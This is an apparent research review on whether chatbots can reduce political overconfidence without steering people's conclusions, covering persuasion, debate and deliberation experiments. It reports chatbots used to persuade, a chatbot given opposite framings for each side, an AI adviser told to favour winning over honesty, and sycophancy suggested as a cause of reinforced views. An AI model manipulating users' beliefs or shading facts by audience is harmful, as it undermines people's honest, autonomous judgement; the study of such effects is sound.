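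Everyone completed a six-item humility questionnaire before and after. Scores rose by 0.26 points on a seven-point scale in the group that learned about humility and by 0.07 in the control group, a difference of 0.19. The difference was still 0.19 two weeks later, when 346 of the 400 participants answered again. This is impressive because humility is usually very stable. The control group's first two sets of scores correlated at 0.90. Longer programmes have often failed to change humility, including a five-week philosophy course that introduced students to the concept.

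Mahjabin and Baten call the effect moderate, at 0.46 standard deviations of the change in people's scores. Measured against the spread of scores at the start, the gain is about a quarter of a standard deviation. The gain was also uneven, with 14.5% of the treatment group improving by more than the researchers' threshold for measurement error, compared with 4.5% of the control group.

A weakness of the questionnaire is that it asked people to describe themselves just after a lesson on why humility is good. They may have learned how a humble person would answer, while the control group had no such lesson. The two-week follow-up helps only a little, because people can remember those answers for that long.

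The study also didn't test whether anyone became less certain about a policy. People can agree that "my beliefs may be wrong" and make an exception for every belief they care about. Someone who became humbler in general might still be 95% sure that a carbon price would ruin the economy. If the lesson carried over to policy, it would probably make well-informed people doubt themselves as much as badly informed people, since it doesn't depend on what they know. Of the approaches in these trials, teaching humility seems the least likely to steer conclusions, but there is no evidence yet that it reduces overconfidence about policy.

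### Arguing for and against the user's view

The clearest evidence that a chatbot can lower people's certainty about their political views comes from an experiment that deliberately tried to weaken those views. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports a trial with 1,968 people. Researchers instructed GPT-4 to strengthen one group's views on issues such as housing, immigration and the economy, and to weaken another's. A third group had a non-political conversation. Attempts to weaken people's views lowered their confidence for up to 21 days. Attempts to strengthen them had no detectable effect.

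Sevi and Mekik describe what appears to be the same experiment and report that confidence fell by an average of about 4 percentage points after three rounds of conversation. Their sample was 1,293 people who took part in both surveys. If it is the same experiment, about a third of the participants missed the second survey, so the evidence that the effect lasts is weaker than the evidence for the immediate fall.

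A 4-point fall in certainty would slightly improve the expected Brier score of someone who is 90% sure but right 70% of the time, from 0.25 to 0.24. It would slightly worsen the score of someone who is 90% sure but right 95% of the time, from 0.050 to 0.056. A single conversation of this kind would close only a fifth of the first person's gap between confidence and accuracy.

The conversations may have failed to strengthen people's views because people who are already very sure have little room to become surer, and a chatbot that agrees with them mostly repeats arguments they know. This would also help reconcile the result with Wu and colleagues' finding that participants became surer after agreeing with an AI about three times as often as they became less sure after disagreeing with one. Those participants rated statements the researchers chose, and probably had weaker views on many of them.

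The experiment doesn't show whether certainty can fall without positions moving. The reported effect is on confidence, which the chatbot lowered while arguing against people's views. Two other studies show how far such arguments can move positions.

#### Polite and blunt opponents

Hruschka and Appel, in *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether it matters how a chatbot disagrees. In two experiments in early 2025, 1,035 Americans gave their positions on Ukraine, the budget deficit, gun regulation and energy policy. The control group then talked about firefighters, while everyone else discussed the subject on which their position was most extreme. The chatbot, based on GPT-4o-mini, disagreed bluntly in one version. In another, it acknowledged the person's view, hedged its own claims and asked questions as it disagreed. The first experiment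 also included a third version, which did the same without asking questions.

Whether the chatbot was blunt or courteous made no detectable difference to how extreme people's positions were. In the two experiments combined, positions moved about 0.3 points closer to the midpoint with either chatbot than in the control group, on a scale where the greatest possible distance from the midpoint is 5. In the first experiment alone, the differences between the groups were not significant.

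Across all groups, extremity fell by 0.55 points in the first experiment and 0.63 in the second. The arguments account for only about 0.3 points, so the control group, who had only talked about firefighters, must have become less extreme too, by about 0.4 points. That is probably regression to the mean, because the researchers had picked each person's most extreme answer.

The chatbot's manner did affect humility. People who talked to the courteous chatbot that asked questions became more willing to say they were open to new information on the subject, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. They also felt warmer towards people who disagreed with them and were more willing to talk to such people. But humility seems to have done little to make positions less extreme. In the second experiment, Hruschka and Appel estimated that it accounted for a change of about 0.04 points.

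This suggests that arguments account for most of the change in people's positions, while courtesy and questions make people more open. If so, a chatbot that asks questions without offering counterarguments might make people humbler without changing their positions. The researchers didn't test that combination. They also didn't measure certainty, and they asked participants all their questions right after the conversation.

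#### A chatbot that argues for the middle

In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) used a chatbot to try to move everyone toward the midpoint of an opinion scale. In the first of two experiments, 811 Americans rated their position on American aid to Ukraine from 1 (stop all support) to 7 (do whatever it takes for Ukraine to win). The midpoint stood for keeping aid at its current level, and Walter excluded people who had already chosen it. Participants then talked with a version of GPT-4o for up to six minutes.

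The chatbot's instructions included different arguments to use with each side. For people who wanted less aid, the instructions gave the cost as about 0.35% of American GDP, with the comment "We don't pay all that much." The figure for people who wanted more aid was about 175 billion dollars, with the comment "We pay a lot." Both figures came from published sources, and Walter had checked the facts. Even so, a supporter and an opponent who compared their conversations afterwards might reasonably feel that the chatbot had manipulated them.

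About 33% of people given the arguments moved closer to the midpoint, compared with 9% in the comparison group. Their average distance from the midpoint also fell by 0.39 points more than the comparison group's. A month later, Walter still found a significant effect on positions in a survey designed to look unrelated, which 70% of participants completed.

The net shift was much smaller because the two sides moved in opposite directions. Relative to the comparison group, support for aid fell by 0.23 points among liberals and rose by 0.09 among conservatives. With equal numbers of each, average support would have fallen by only 0.07 points on the seven-point scale. Yet the chatbot openly promoted a particular policy, and after the conversation 7.5 times as many people chose that policy as in the comparison group. A net shift near zero is therefore poor evidence that a chatbot is neutral when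 it recommends a middle position.

People who had talked to this chatbot were slightly less certain of their answers afterwards than people in the comparison group. The comparison group had talked to a second chatbot, which Walter calls neutral but which was instructed to make people feel validated and leave them with "stronger confidence in their chosen stance". Some or all of the difference could therefore have come from the second chatbot making people more certain, rather than from the first chatbot's arguments making people less certain.

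The second experiment, on immigration, suggests this may be what happened. Walter compared the chatbot with a text listing the same arguments, and with human persuaders who could earn a dollar for changing their partner's mind. Certainty didn't fall significantly in any group. It rose by an estimated 1.1 points among people who talked to the chatbot, which could easily be chance, and didn't change among those who read the text. Among those who talked to a human, it rose significantly, by 2.9 points.

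Meanwhile, positions moved towards the midpoint by 0.14 points among people who had talked to the chatbot and by 0.24 among those who had read the text. The study had no group that only answered twice, so regression to the mean may account for some of this shift. Taken at face value, the result is the reverse of what the separability view requires, because people changed their positions a little and were as sure of the new ones as they had been of the old.

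### Contradicting what people expect of each party

In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, 1,983 Democrats and Republicans each chose a political issue, wrote down their view of it, and then had up to four exchanges with a version of GPT-4.1. The chatbot presented itself as a Democrat or a Republican and either shared the person's view or opposed it. The researchers were mainly interested in which party it claimed to belong to.

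Before the conversations, people felt on average 47.5 points warmer towards their own party than towards the other, on a scale from 0 to 100. The comparison group talked to a chatbot from their own party that agreed with them. Relative to that group, the gap shrank by 5.3 points when a chatbot from the other party agreed with people, mainly because they felt warmer towards that party. It shrank by 3.1 points when a chatbot from their own party disagreed with them, mainly because they felt less warm towards their own party.

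When a chatbot from the other party agreed with people, the distance they perceived between the two parties' positions on the issue also fell, by 9.6 points out of 100. The researchers detected no change in how extreme people's own positions were.

This result is encouraging for anyone who wants a chatbot to change something about people's political thinking without changing their conclusions. However, the change was in people's view of the two parties. Learning that some of your allies disagree with you might be a good reason to be less sure of your position, but the reported outcomes didn't include certainty. The study also had no group that talked about something non-political, so if all four kinds of conversation had moved positions by the same amount, the comparison would not have detected it.

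A disagreeing chatbot from people's own side reduced polarisation among Democrats but had no significant effect among Republicans. Nearly all the effects had disappeared when 1,627 people answered again at least four weeks later. People were also less satisfied with the more effective conversations. Those who talked to a disagreeing chatbot from their own side rated their satisfaction 0.8 points lower on a five-point scale than the comparison group did, so users who can choose their chatbot might not choose this one.

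### Questioning, teaching and arguing compared

| Trial | What the chatbot was meant to achieve | Comparison | Certainty, or the nearest measure | Positions | Last measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks* | Reflection and doubt | Written reflection | Agreement fell about as much as with writing | Not separate from certainty | Same day |
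| Argyle and colleagues | The opposing view | Board games | No result in the article | Typically 2.5 to 4 points towards the opposing view | Same day |
| Mahjabin and Baten | More humility in general | Unrelated chat | Humility up 0.19 points on a 7-point scale | Not the subject | 14 days |
| Sevi and Mekik | Stronger or weaker confidence | Neutral chat | Confidence down about 4 points when challenged | Not part of the reported result | 10 to 21 days |
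| Hruschka and Appel | The opposing view | Firefighters | Humility rose when the chatbot listened and asked questions | About 0.3 points closer to the midpoint | Same day |
| Walter, first experiment | The midpoint | A chatbot that reinforced people's views | Slightly lower certainty | 0.39 points closer to the midpoint | One month, positions only |
| Walter, second experiment | The midpoint | Human persuaders or a text | No significant change with the chatbot | 0.14 points closer to the midpoint | Same day |
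| *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* | A surprising match of party and view | An agreeing chatbot from the user's party | Not among the reported outcomes | No detectable change in extremity | At least four weeks |

The trials can't establish whether questioning, teaching or arguing lowers certainty most, because they used different scales, subjects and comparison groups. Argyle and colleagues came closest to a direct test when they compared interviewing people with arguing with them, but that comparison concerns positions rather than certainty. Arguing has the best evidence for lowering certainty. This is a problem for the separability view, because arguing is also the approach that most clearly moves people's positions.

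Arguing may lower certainty because it tells people something new. If so, a chatbot could supply that information without taking a side. Some of Walter's data fit this idea. In the second experiment, people who said they had learned more also tended to move further towards the midpoint, particularly if they trusted the source. In conversations with the chatbot, each additional argument was associated with less movement. These are correlations, and people who had already changed their minds may have been more inclined to say they had learned something. But if information matters more than pressure, a designer has less reason to give the chatbot a target.

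It is also unclear how much the conversation itself contributes. Listing reservations in a text box weakened conspiracy beliefs at least as much as talking to Chip did. A single generic message moved opinions about as far as six turns of argument, and a page of text brought people at least as close to the midpoint as a chatbot did. Still, Walter's participants enjoyed the chatbot more than the text and felt it dealt better with their individual concerns, which could matter a great deal outside a paid study, where nobody has to finish the page. A text is easier to check for steering, because supporters and opponents can read it in advance and see that everyone gets the same one.

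None of these trials compared people's certainty about a policy with how often they were right about it, so a 4-point fall in confidence could have come mostly from overconfident people or mostly from people whose confidence was justified. In the trial of Chip, reflection also weakened ordinary beliefs about food, which suggests that questions alone don't limit doubt to poorly supported beliefs. To do that, a chatbot probably has to present evidence, which someone has to choose.

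## Whether hearing both sides corrects certainty

If a chatbot has to present evidence, it could present both sides' evidence and leave the user to decide. Juries work this way, and so do deliberative polls, in which citizens hear from opponents and competing experts. Researchers have tried AI versions of both. Experiments on AI deliberation use real policy proposals, but they mostly measure which positions people take. Experiments on AI debate come closest to measuring whether people's certainty becomes better justified, though they use factual claims instead of policy proposals.

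### Two AI debaters and a human judge

In 2018 the AI researchers Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two systems argue for opposite answers, and a person decides which made the better case. The researchers hoped that exposing a false answer would be easier than defending it.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested whether debate helps people who already have strong opinions. They recruited 68 Americans as judges. Half accepted mainstream science on Covid-19, and half believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work. The judges assessed claims such as whether pregnant women are at greater risk of severe illness from the virus. Each session went like this:

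1. The judge said whether a claim was true or false, and how confident they were, from 0 to 100.
2. Two copies of GPT-4o argued, one for "true" and one for "false", citing sources that the judge could not read.
3. The judge put questions to either debater, and the exchange ran for three rounds.
4. The judge answered again.

In other sessions, which the researchers call consultancy, one copy of GPT-4o argued for a randomly chosen answer, which was correct about half the time.

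| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% | 0.272 | 0.231 |
| One adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% | 0.266 | 0.335 |

This is the most direct evidence on whether a conversation with AI improves calibration, because the researchers recorded people's confidence before and after and could check every answer. Someone who says 50% to everything scores 0.25. The judges did worse than that before a debate and slightly better than that afterward.

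Part of the improvement in the Brier score came from getting more answers right. The component of the score that depends only on accuracy is 0.233 (0.632 × 0.368) when 63.2% of answers are right and 0.210 when 70.1% are. That difference accounts for 0.023 of the 0.041 improvement, and the other 0.018 came from confidence that better matched the answers. With one adviser, accuracy hardly changed, so nearly all of the 0.069 deterioration came from misplaced confidence.

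The single adviser often persuaded judges even when it was wrong. Judges changed their answers in 75% of sessions when it correctly disagreed with them, and in 51% when it wrongly disagreed. In a debate, someone was always there to dispute the false claim.

Judges from both camps gained about 7 points of accuracy from debate, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a method that doesn't favour one side. But they remained overconfident afterwards, especially when more than 80% sure. Among mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after, confidence rose by about 10 points with debate and 20 with the adviser. Judges who began at least 70% sure of a wrong answer corrected it in only a third of debates.

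#### What the comparison leaves open

All 68 judges did the consultancy sessions first. Rahman and colleagues then invited the 51 who had engaged most thoughtfully to judge debates, rather than assigning judges at random. The debate judges were therefore a more careful group and had already practised. The two groups started with similar accuracy, which suggests that the debate judges knew no more about Covid-19, but they may have been better at weighing arguments. Each judge also did several sessions, so the 448 sessions of each kind provide less information than sessions with 448 different people would.

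The adviser's instructions also put winning ahead of complete honesty, and it defended a falsehood half the time. An ordinary chatbot is meant to give the right answer, so the experiment doesn't show that a debate would work better than asking one.

The confidence scale is also a problem. Nobody should be less than 50% sure of the answer they prefer out of two, yet some judges gave ratings of 40 or below. They probably meant "not very sure". If the researchers treated these ratings as probabilities when calculating Brier scores, as they did in their calibration charts, a judge who said 20 and was right would get a poor score of 0.64. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from hesitant judges giving higher ratings.

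The largest limitation for policy is that every claim had a known answer, so the results apply only to the factual parts of a policy question.

### Becoming more accurate and more certain

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) avoided some of these problems. Each participant judged only one claim, so nobody had practised. The claims concerned scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion and 3D-printed organs. Participants chose between a true statement and a plausible false one, read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Others questioned a single AI adviser instead of reading a debate.

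| | Accuracy | Average confidence | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate (92 people) | 41.3% → 57.6% | 58.2 → 67.9 | 16.9 → 10.3 |
| One adviser (80 people) | 51.3% → 48.8% | 57.4 → 73.4 | 6.2 → 24.6 |

People became more certain after a debate, but their accuracy rose more, so the gap between the two narrowed. Subtracting accuracy from certainty gives only a rough measure of overconfidence, because the certainty scale ran from "not at all confident" to "extremely confident" and participants may not have read it as a percentage chance of being right. Still, the result shows that a conversation can reduce overconfidence without lowering certainty. Researchers who checked only whether certainty fell would have missed this improvement.

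The debates also mainly changed the minds of people who were wrong. Of the 54 who began with the wrong answer, 19 corrected it, while only 4 of the 38 who began with the right answer abandoned it. With the single adviser, about as many people abandoned a right answer (18 of 41) as corrected a wrong one (16 of 39).

These gains started from a low base, and even after the debate only 53 of the 92 people were right, which is hard to distinguish from chance. High confidence was informative but exaggerated. When Carro and colleagues pooled these participants with others who had read debates, those who were at least 85% confident were right 75% of the time.

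For questions like these, asking a chatbot directly may work better than judging a debate. AI judges given no prior beliefs averaged about 80% on the same questions before reading any arguments. Debate seems more useful when people have reason to distrust the adviser, or when there is no answer everyone would accept. Policy arguments often meet both conditions, but the researchers avoided politically polarised subjects because many have no objective answer to score a judge against.

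### When the user argues one side

A chatbot can also debate with the user. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) had 527 Americans argue about subjects such as postal voting, trade unions and oil drilling. Some defended their own view against GPT-5.1, while others argued against their own view and the chatbot defended it. A comparison group of 58 wrote essays for one side or the other without a chatbot.

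Everyone who used the chatbot saw arguments for both sides, but the results depended on which side they argued themselves. People who defended their own view moved further towards the other side than those who played devil's advocate, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. They also moved further than people who defended their own view in an essay. The devil's advocates moved no further than people who wrote a devil's advocate essay alone, and reported less understanding of the other side's perspective.

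Zhu and colleagues suggest that people are less inclined to reconsider their views when a knowledgeable, eloquent chatbot agrees with them. If so, when a fluent chatbot argues one side and an amateur argues the other, the chatbot's side has an advantage even though the conversation contains both. A designer who wants to avoid steering would do better to have the chatbot argue both sides, as in the Covid-19 debates, than to have the user argue one.

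People asked to argue against their own view ended up with a smaller difference between how they saw their allies and their opponents when the chatbot treated the conversation as a joint search for common ground than when it tried to win. But about 17% of the people given this task didn't do it, which probably weakened the results. Among people who had defended their own view, the reduction in hostility had disappeared two weeks later.

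The researchers measured participants' positions, empathy and feelings about opponents, but not their certainty. The experiment adds to the evidence that arguing with a chatbot changes people's attitudes, but it doesn't show whether they become better calibrated.

### What deliberative polls do

James Fishkin designed deliberative polls in the 1980s to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had the time and information to consider it. An ordinary poll records people's current opinions, even if they have given the issue little thought. A deliberative poll uses a random sample, so its organisers can treat the final answers as an estimate of what the whole country would say after the same preparation.

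America in One Room is the best-known American series of deliberative polls. In 2019, 523 people discussed subjects that included taxes and benefits. The 2021 poll, on climate and energy, had 962 participants, and the 2022 poll, on voting and democratic reform, had 582.

Hewitt and colleagues review this research and report that average opinions often move substantially and that participants learn facts about the subject. Participants also tend to become less polarised on complex policies, though not necessarily on questions where their answers mostly express identity. In the polls Hewitt and colleagues analysed, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

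Learning facts should give people better grounds for some of their certainty, but the polls can't confirm this because their questions about the proposals measure only people's positions.

### Six chatbots and the same proposals

Hewitt and colleagues used these polls as a standard for judging chatbots in an experiment called DeliberationBench. They recruited 4,088 Americans and took 65 proposals from the three America in One Room polls and a 2023 Meta-sponsored forum on AI chatbots. Of these proposals, 36 concerned how chatbots should behave. The other 29 covered climate and energy, taxes, benefits and voting. They included a wealth tax on the richest Americans and ending coal emissions by 2035.

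Each participant gave their position on the proposals in one topic and then talked to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three-quarters discussed the topic, for about ten minutes on average, and the rest discussed travel. The researchers wanted to test the chatbots as people normally use them, so they gave the models few instructions beyond not revealing their names. The researchers suggested that participants use the chatbot as a partner for exploring their own views.

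About 44% of those who discussed a policy topic said afterwards that the conversation had changed their views. For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change with the change in the original poll. The two were correlated for both the political proposals (p = 0.02) and those about chatbots (p = 0.01), meaning that a match this close would be unlikely by chance. They also found significant correlations when they analyzed people separately by party and by initial attitude. For the political proposals, they could divide people only by party because the polls' other subgroup results were unpublished.

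The travel group showed no significant correlation, so the researchers conclude that discussing the policy produced the match. They are probably right, but a correlation would have been harder to detect in the travel group because it was only a third as large. Directly testing the difference between the two groups would provide stronger evidence.

#### The same direction, a different spread

The polls brought people closer together, and the chatbots did not.

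| Change, on a 0–10 scale | Deliberative polls | Chatbot conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of positions, political proposals | −0.13 | +0.11 |
| Standard deviation of positions, proposals about chatbots | −0.13 | +0.10 |
| Gap between the average Democrat and Republican | −0.31 | +0.03 |

The standard deviation of people's answers rose by a statistically significant amount after the conversation, but the difference between this rise and the change in the travel group fell just short of significance (p = 0.07). It is therefore uncertain whether the conversations pushed people's views apart. The evidence is stronger that they failed to bring views together as the polls had.

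Averages can move in the same direction while the spread moves in opposite ones, as an example with four people shows:

| Support for a carbon price, 0–10 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Before: 2, 4, 6, 8 | 5 | 2.24 |
| After a poll: 4, 5, 7, 8 | 6 | 1.58 |
| After a chatbot: 2, 5, 8, 9 | 6 | 2.74 |

Average support for the policy rises by one point in both the poll and the chatbot conversations. Most of the rise in the poll comes from opponents who now see some merit in the policy, while most of the rise with the chatbot comes from supporters who have become more enthusiastic. A comparison of average changes would show no difference between the two.

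Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy could explain the difference, because political opponents are less sycophantic than chatbots, but they did not test this. The difference could also arise because chatbot users decide what to ask, and supporters of a policy may ask mostly about its benefits. In a deliberative poll, people on the other side choose some of the questions.

The six models had very similar effects on people's positions, even though participants liked some much more than others. They rated DeepSeek's model as accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 lower on most measures. So how much people enjoy a chatbot seems to be a poor guide to how it influences them.

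The experiment didn't measure certainty. Every question about the proposals listed in Hewitt and colleagues' supplement asks for a position. Participants could also answer "don't know", and more of those answers after the conversation would have been a sign of growing doubt. But the researchers left these answers out of their chart of how many people supported and opposed each proposal.

### Whether the same direction means the same reasoning

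Hewitt and colleagues accept that chatbots may change minds through a different mechanism from deliberation. How much this matters depends on what that mechanism is.

Both processes may give people the same information, which would be harmless. Briefing materials and chatbots' training texts draw on much of the same research. If a poll participant and a chatbot user both learn that nuclear plants emit very little carbon, both may become more favourable to nuclear power. The chatbot user would have changed their mind for a good reason, even without deliberating with anyone.

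Some evidence suggests that people can do much of their deliberating alone. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, cite research on citizens' juries, small panels that study a policy and then make recommendations. Members' attitudes changed more while they were gathering information and reflecting than during the formal group discussion. If that is typical, a chatbot that informs people well could produce much of deliberation's effect on opinions without a group discussion.

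Another explanation is that briefing materials and chatbots lean the same way, in which case a match between them would show only a shared bias. A third possibility is reinforcement, which best fits the figures on the spread of opinion. If supporters become keener and opponents ignore what they hear, average support will rise just as it would if good arguments had persuaded opponents.

The objection therefore refutes the claim that talking to these chatbots amounts to deliberation. But the match still has some value, because a chatbot that pushed people in arbitrary directions, or always towards its maker's interests, would probably not have produced it.

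A further experiment could separate the explanations. One group would talk to a chatbot, another would only read the poll's briefing materials, and a third would discuss the proposals with opponents. Everyone would take a quiz on the facts, rate their certainty and give the best argument against their own position. If the chatbot users learned as much as the others and could state the opposing case as well, the chatbot's effect would resemble that of deliberation in more than its direction. If they had merely become surer of what they already thought, they would do worse than the others on the quiz and in stating the opposing case.

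### Using AI to help people deliberate with one another

If deliberation works partly because opponents are present, AI could help people talk to each other instead of taking the opponents' place. But discussion alone does not guarantee better judgement. Some of Carro and colleagues' participants discussed the claim in small groups after reading a debate. Their accuracy stayed at about 62%, while their confidence rose from 56 before the debate to 71 by the end.

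An early system of this kind was the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind described in 2024 and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain how it works:

1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion, for example on whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many statements that the whole group might accept.
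3. Another model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select the best ones.
4. Members rank the selected statements and write criticisms of the winner.
5. The system uses the criticisms to produce revised statements, and members vote again.

A round took about 15 minutes. Participants endorsed the system's statements more than those of human mediators, and groups were less divided afterwards. The system weighted majority and minority opinions proportionately at first, but gave minority opinions too much weight after the criticisms. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a representative British sample, separate groups moved in the same direction on some subjects, which produced a net shift in opinion.

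The choice of voting rule can favour a side. Suppose two supporters of a carbon price and one opponent rate two statements from 1 to 7. They give an enthusiastic statement 7, 7 and 1, and a lukewarm one 4, 4 and 4. The enthusiastic statement wins by 15 to 12 if the scores are added up, but the lukewarm one wins by 4 to 1 if only the least satisfied person's score counts. Tessler and colleagues, who tried both kinds of rule in earlier work, regard the explicit rule as an advantage because people can at least see it and argue about it, unlike a preference hidden inside a language model.

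A person can endorse a group statement without becoming less sure of their own view. The opponent in the example could accept the lukewarm statement as a compromise and remain certain that the policy is a mistake.

*Habermolt* (2026) notes that such systems are limited in practice because participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It proposes sending AI representatives to deliberate on people's behalf. This would save people time, but someone who lets a representative do the listening hears neither side and has no new reason to revise how sure they are.

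#### Reflecting before the discussion

Li and colleagues used a chatbot only to prepare people for a discussion with each other. They studied 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. The groups discussed police use of live facial recognition, work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) or ending federal funding for public broadcasting. Beforehand, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing or watched an unrelated video.

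Groups that had prepared with the chatbot then had better discussions than the others, by about 0.3 standard deviations on an index of how well participants gave reasons and respected counterarguments. The improvement was concentrated in groups whose members disagreed, with no detectable difference where everyone had started on the same side. One reason for caution is that the researchers used the same language model to run the chatbot and to score the discussions, though they checked a sample of the scores against another model and against human judgement.

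The chatbot seems to have led people to reconsider earlier, without changing how much they moved overall. After the preparation, 30% of the chatbot group had changed their answer, compared with 23% of the writing group and 17% of the video group. During the discussion, the video group moved more than the chatbot group. By the end, average movement was nearly the same in all three groups, at 0.73 to 0.79 points on a seven-point scale, with no detectable difference in direction.

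This is better evidence against steering than a correlation with old polls, because the researchers assigned people at random and then had them discuss the issues with real opponents. It still doesn't establish that the chatbot had no effect on the direction of people's views, which would take an equivalence test. The discussions themselves also shifted views, by an average of about a third of a point against facial recognition and against the Medicaid requirements, whichever preparation participants had done.

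Li and colleagues measured participants' certainty after the preparation and again after the discussion. They didn't measure it at the start because they worried that extra questions would themselves prompt reflection. The experiment therefore can't show how far anyone's certainty fell, but it can compare the groups. At the end, the groups still differed significantly in empathy, readiness to discuss the policy and self-rated understanding, but not in certainty.

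Immediately afterwards, people who had answered the questions in writing without the chatbot rated their understanding of the policy lower than the video group did, yet took more extreme positions. The chatbot produced neither effect. The writing group's results suggest that admitting ignorance does not always make people more moderate.

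## How far chatbots move people's conclusions

In a single conversation, a chatbot told to persuade typically moves people's positions by about 10 points on a 100-point scale. A chatbot that only answers questions about a policy seems to move them very little, and one that argued discreetly during eight weeks of everyday use hardly moved them at all. A chatbot meant to reduce overconfidence would fall somewhere between these cases, because people would need to discuss policy with it long enough to learn something, but it wouldn't try to win them over to one side.

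### Chatbots with instructions to persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in 2025, reports the largest trials. Across three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a language model and rated it again. The researchers tested 19 models and told each one which stance to argue for. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved people 9.4 points towards that stance, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation.

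Talking to GPT-4o moved people 41% further than reading a 200-word message it had written. Argyle and colleagues had found little difference between messages and conversations, but their study had far fewer participants. Tailoring the arguments to each person added less than half a point on average. OpenAI's own training had a larger effect, with the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moving people 3.5 points further than the August 2024 version. A routine update can therefore change how strongly a chatbot influences its users, perhaps without anyone intending it.

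Chatbots can also change how people feel about candidates. Lin and colleagues had 12 models talk with voters before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Tadepalli (2026) notes in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the effects were several times larger than those of typical political advertisements. However, the advertising results come from earlier studies by other researchers, with different participants.

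Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, made a more direct comparison in two experiments with 19,145 people. In the first, some people watched a short campaign video in favour of letting illegal immigrants pay the lower university fees charged to state residents, and others talked to a chatbot that argued for it. Compared with people who watched an unrelated video, support was 13.5 percentage points higher after the campaign video and 20.3 points higher after the chatbot. Chatbots that argued against a higher minimum wage moved opinion by 13.6 points, compared with 5.9 for a video, but a technical fault had blanked out that video, so the researchers adapted the 5.9 figure from an earlier study.

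Comparing the chatbots with the videos is useful to a campaign deciding what to pay for. It doesn't show that AI makes better arguments, because the videos lasted no more than a minute, while the chatbots wrote a median of 614 words.

#### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported experiments that compared AI models with skilled human persuaders. In 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, either an AI model or a human persuader argued for an assigned position, which in the first three experiments was about British policy.

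| Human persuaders | Preparation and incentives | Points moved | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | A £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice, prizes of up to £1,000 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice, £140 an hour | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | Chose the issues, eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
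| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | Practised against the AI and saw what it would have written | 9.7 | 4.1 |

No individual human persuader did better than the AI by more than chance would explain. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

In a fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people who had discussed something unrelated, those who talked to an AI gave 21 pence more on average, and those who talked to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years gave 7 pence more.

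Most of the effect on attitudes faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, a difference small enough to be chance. The *Science* study had found that about 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. A conversation could therefore matter a great deal the day before a referendum but very little if it took place a year earlier, unless people had others like it.

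### How much the chatbot says

The *Science* study tested eight persuasion strategies, including storytelling and appeals to moral values. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Conditions in which models made more factual claims also tended to be more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per extra claim.

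Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by limiting the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and message length. The AI normally replied in under a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Under the limits, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. People said they learned less from the limited AI and found its arguments weaker. Their enjoyment and their sense of being understood also fell, but only about half as much.

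This is good evidence that the AI's advantage comes from how much it writes, but weaker evidence that factual claims are what persuade people, because a shorter message also has less room for everything else. However, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words.

Chen and colleagues' results complicate this account. They used the *Science* study's instruction to provide information and found no overall benefit. The effect depended on the model, as the percentage-point changes in their second experiment show:

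| Model | Told only to persuade | Told to persuade with information |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |

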